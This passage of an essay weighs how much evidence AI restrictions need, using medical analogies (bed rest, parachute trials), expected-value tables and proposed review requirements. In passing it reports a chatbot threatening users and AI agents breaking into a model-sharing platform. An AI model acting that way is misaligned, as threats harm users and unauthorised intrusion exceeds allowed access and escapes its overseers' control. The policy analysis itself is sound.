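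Kapoor and Narayanan's point about substitutes is strong because it describes the problem of displacement. When Moonshot weakened its model's hacking skills, attackers could already download a model from DeepSeek that was better at hacking. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't hold resilience to the standard they set for restrictions. Nobody has shown that screening orders prevents outbreaks, and this would be hard to show because such outbreaks are so rare. A few months' delay can also be valuable. Mozilla, for instance, used its early access to Claude Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders more time can help, so their main objection is to restrictions that last and spread.

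By these three features, some restrictions need much stronger evidence than others. A company that blocks its own image service from editing photographs of real people is responding to harm that has already happened, and it bypasses no legislature. The block still burdens people who want to repair a family photograph, but the evidence required should be fairly low. The US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, had all three features, so by this standard it needed strong evidence.

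### The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had already replied to calls for a high standard of proof. They argue first that companies hold much of the evidence and can withhold it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

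A regulator who waits for proof may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies have little reason to provide. Other industries have exploited this. In 1965, a cancer doctor testified to the US Congress that it should not act on the dangers of tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and his colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, the European Union fully met nine of them in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each met one, by having a national AI institute.

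This is a convincing argument for disclosure, but it doesn't settle whether to block photo editing, because a block is a substantive rule. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it, and doctors were similarly confident that bed rest was harmless. Casper and colleagues mention staged release as a practice their measures might involve, but delaying a release can keep a useful tool from people who defend computer systems.

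A bigger problem for a reviewer is that none of the 15 measures requires a comparison. Even if every developer complied with all of them, the reviewer would have many documents about risks and safeguards but no group of people without the restriction, and so could not calculate a risk ratio.

### Using evidence and producing it

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call for policy that uses the available evidence and also generates more. Because the science of AI is immature, they would accept a wider range of evidence than medicine does, including historical cases, simulations and attempts to break a system's safeguards. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They also recommend rules that produce evidence, such as protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting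 harm after release.

The nuclear example is persuasive because physicists had tested the theory behind it. Nobody has a similarly tested theory of what people do when an image service refuses their request. Doctors who prescribed bed rest, or drugs for irregular heartbeats, also relied on a plausible theory to predict a benefit.

Historical cases are also easy to cherry-pick. Bommasani and colleagues discuss tobacco, where companies suppressed research and the public suffered. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss encryption, which the US government once restricted and which later made online banking possible. A systematic review of restrictions on past technologies would be more informative than either example, because the reviewers would have to decide in advance how to choose cases.

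The California report also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This is also good advice for judging restrictions, because a restriction on AI cannot prevent more harm than AI adds.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term but build up the staff, legal powers and information needed to regulate later. This would mostly cost taxpayers rather than companies. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about blocks, filters and delays, and much less about collecting data on them.

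### Restrictions that might be too obvious to test

Some measures work so well that a trial would be absurd. Smith and Pell made this point as a joke in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003). They searched medical databases for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical advocates of trials volunteer for one. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, while only about one parachute jump in 90,000 is fatal, and neither chance nor bias could explain a difference that large.

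Other researchers later ran the trial as a joke. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), 23 people jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group died or was seriously injured. The trial illustrates how people who already believe in a measure may agree to test it only where it hardly matters. For example, an ethics committee might allow an image service to test its block only on users who edit pictures of themselves. That trial would probably find no effect, but the result wouldn't show what the block does for other people.

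People often call a treatment a parachute when it isn't one. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, went through 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell's joke and found 35 that compared a medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had completed, started or planned trials of 22 of these practices:

| Result of the trials | Practices |
|---|---|
| Clear benefit | 6 |
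| Mixed results | 5 |
| No benefit, or net harm | 5 |
| Trial stopped early | 2 |
| No results yet | 4 |

Even the treatments that worked were much less effective than a parachute. For the five with usable figures, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit.

These numbers are rough. The list counts two practices twice, stents for narrowed kidney arteries and training with medical simulators, so the 16 results come from 14 practices. The 13 practices without a trial include emergency help with breathing, which may well be as clearly effective as a parachute. Researchers had little reason to test the most obvious cases, so the tested ones probably make the parachute analogy look weaker than it is. Still, doctors' confidence was a poor guide to whether a practice worked. Bed rest was not an isolated mistake, since *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials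 in three medical journals* identified 396 cases in which trials contradicted established practice.

### A test to apply beforehand

Paul Glasziou, who worked on the 1999 review of bed rest, later helped to write a test for when doctors can trust a treatment's effect without a randomised trial. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) suggest that they can if the treatment changes the rate of an outcome more than tenfold and chance would produce such a difference less than one time in 100. This is easiest to show when the condition was stable before treatment and changes rapidly afterwards.

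One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The child's mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, the ratio of the two rates is:

1 ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

The 0.5 replaces the zero removals in those two hours to avoid dividing by zero. A single success could still have been lucky and selectively reported, so Glasziou and colleagues also looked for a series of cases. They found one in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children.

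An AI restriction would have to cut a previously stable harm by more than 90% to pass. The measures against Grok's sexualised images don't clearly pass, because the known fall was only about 80% and the harm had not been stable beforehand.

The earlier model of a capability restriction can help a company judge in advance how likely the restriction is to be a parachute. The model multiplies three fractions, so harm can fall by more than 90% only if each exceeds 0.9. A restriction therefore cannot be a parachute if more than a tenth of attackers get past it, more than a tenth of those it stops go elsewhere, or attackers without the system are more than a tenth as successful as those with it.

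| Restriction | What could defeat it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software denies an AI agent permission to delete files | A fault in the software | A parachute |
| A bank caps an agent's spending at $50 a day | A fault at the bank, or a second account | A parachute |
| An image service blocks edits of real people | Dozens of other apps | Bed rest |
| A filter refuses requests for help with hacking | Other models, and attackers' own skill | Bed rest |
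| A chatbot reminds users to take a break | Users who ignore it | Bed rest |

The measures that resemble parachutes protect people from an agent's mistakes, and those people have no reason to get around them. Companies could adopt these measures without a trial of whether they work. They might still need a trial to find out whether a $50 spending limit is better than a $200 one, because the difference would be smaller than between having a limit and having none, and a tighter limit blocks more legitimate purchases.

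### Where the comparison with bed rest fails

Bed rest shows the risk of trusting a treatment because its mechanism is plausible, but it is a poor model for deciding what to do about AI. Users share ways around a block, so a block that worked in January may fail by June, whereas illnesses don't adapt to defeat a treatment. Reviewers of AI restrictions would have to treat their results as temporary.

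A patient on bed rest also gets both the benefit and the harm. If nobody can show a benefit, the doctor has no good reason to impose the harm, and the patient can refuse. An image service's block inconveniences its users but mainly protects other people from appearing in fake nudes. Leaving users unrestricted until someone proves a benefit puts that risk on people who never agreed to it.

Doctors can also stop prescribing bed rest, although this won't undo any blood clots it has already caused. A company can likewise lift a block in a day, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

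Finally, the alternative to bed rest was ordinary life, which people already understood fairly well, whereas releasing a new AI model without restrictions is itself a new intervention with unknown effects. A lack of proof that a restriction works therefore does not show that release without it is safe. For example, the 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory proved neither that the AI models needed restrictions nor that they were safe without them.

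### Comparing the costs of being wrong

A decision-maker can multiply the cost of each possible mistake by its probability. Suppose the company that runs a shopping agent is considering an approval step before each payment. The step would cost users $2 million a year in lost time. It has a 40% chance of working, and if it does, it would prevent $4 million a year in mistaken purchases. These purchases are reversible because sellers can give refunds. A one-year trial would show whether the step works.

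| Decision | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never introduce the step | $0 |
| Introduce it and never test it | 10 × (0.4 × 4 − 2) = −$4 million |
| Test it for a year, then introduce it only if it works | 9 × 0.4 × (4 − 2) = $7.2 million |
| Introduce it now, test it in the first year and keep it only if it works | (0.4 × 4 − 2) + 7.2 = $6.8 million |

The table leaves out the cost of the trial and assumes the step applies to everyone or no one during the first year. Running the test at all matters far more than whether the company acts before or after it, which makes a difference of only $0.4 million.

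Now suppose a developer wants to release an open-weight model. It could hold the model back for a year of testing, which would cost $200 million in lost benefits. There is a 1% chance that the model would enable a catastrophe costing $100 billion, and an 80% chance that the tests would reveal this danger if it exists. The developer should wait if:

p × q × L × (1 − d) > C

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, q is the probability that the tests reveal the danger, L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of waiting. The last term contains d, the probability that a competitor's model would cause the same catastrophe anyway. If d is zero, the left side is 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 billion, or $800 million. Waiting is then worth four times its cost, even though there is a 99% chance that the model is safe.

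But if d is 80%, the left side falls to $160 million and the developer should release the model. This is the main point on which the two camps disagree. Casper and his colleagues stress losses that nobody has yet observed, while Kapoor and Narayanan stress how soon a substitute will arrive. The developer should also release the model if d is zero and p is below 0.25%, but no review could estimate p that precisely. Some people would reject the calculation because it treats one irreversible catastrophe as equivalent to many small losses that society can recover from.

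The image service combines features of both examples. The company can easily lift its block, but a victim cannot recall an image that other people have copied. So it would be reasonable to impose the block first, provided the company also collects the data to find out whether it works.

### What a later review would need

A company or government could attach four requirements to a restriction when it starts:

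| Requirement | For the image service | Mistake it would help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A registered protocol | The company publishes its main outcome and planned analysis before the block begins | Reporting only the outcome that improved |
| Randomized introduction dates | A lottery decides which regions get the block first | Crediting the block with a fall that would have happened anyway |
| Access to logs | Independent researchers get daily counts of requests, refusals and completed edits in each region, including from before the block | Relying on figures the company selected |
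| Common outcome definitions | Every service and support organisation counts victims in the same way | Comparing bikini pictures in one study with victims in another |

Access to logs is risky because the records may contain the photographs that the block is meant to protect. Counts would be enough for most purposes, if a small sample were checked to confirm that they are accurate.

No law or agreement of 2025 or 2026 seems to require all four, and none seems to require randomized introduction dates. The EU's AI Act, whose duties are some of the most extensive, requires providers of high-risk systems to meet standards for risk management, documentation and human oversight, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which describes laws as of mid-August 2026. Documentation would help a reviewer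 check whether a restriction was in place, but these duties do not require a developer to compare people with and without the restriction.

Incident reports are the closest thing reviewers have to a shared outcome measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines the Act's reporting duty after an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It warns that the duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose. Even if every incident were reported, the reports would not give reviewers a comparison group.

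*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal provisions into areas such as risk assessment, evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents, but has no separate area for studies of whether a restriction reduces harm. The American framework for early access to models is voluntary, and outside reviewers learn nothing from it if the results stay secret. Access to logs can also depend on whether a company agrees to share them. X refused a request for data from the researchers who studied Grok.

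Randomized start dates would be the hardest requirement to write into law, because courts may object to treating similar regions differently. But legislators often delay parts of a law. The AI Act's bans on certain practices began to apply in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and a later regulation changed several other dates. These dates varied by type of rule, not randomly by region, so they did not create the comparison groups a reviewer would need.
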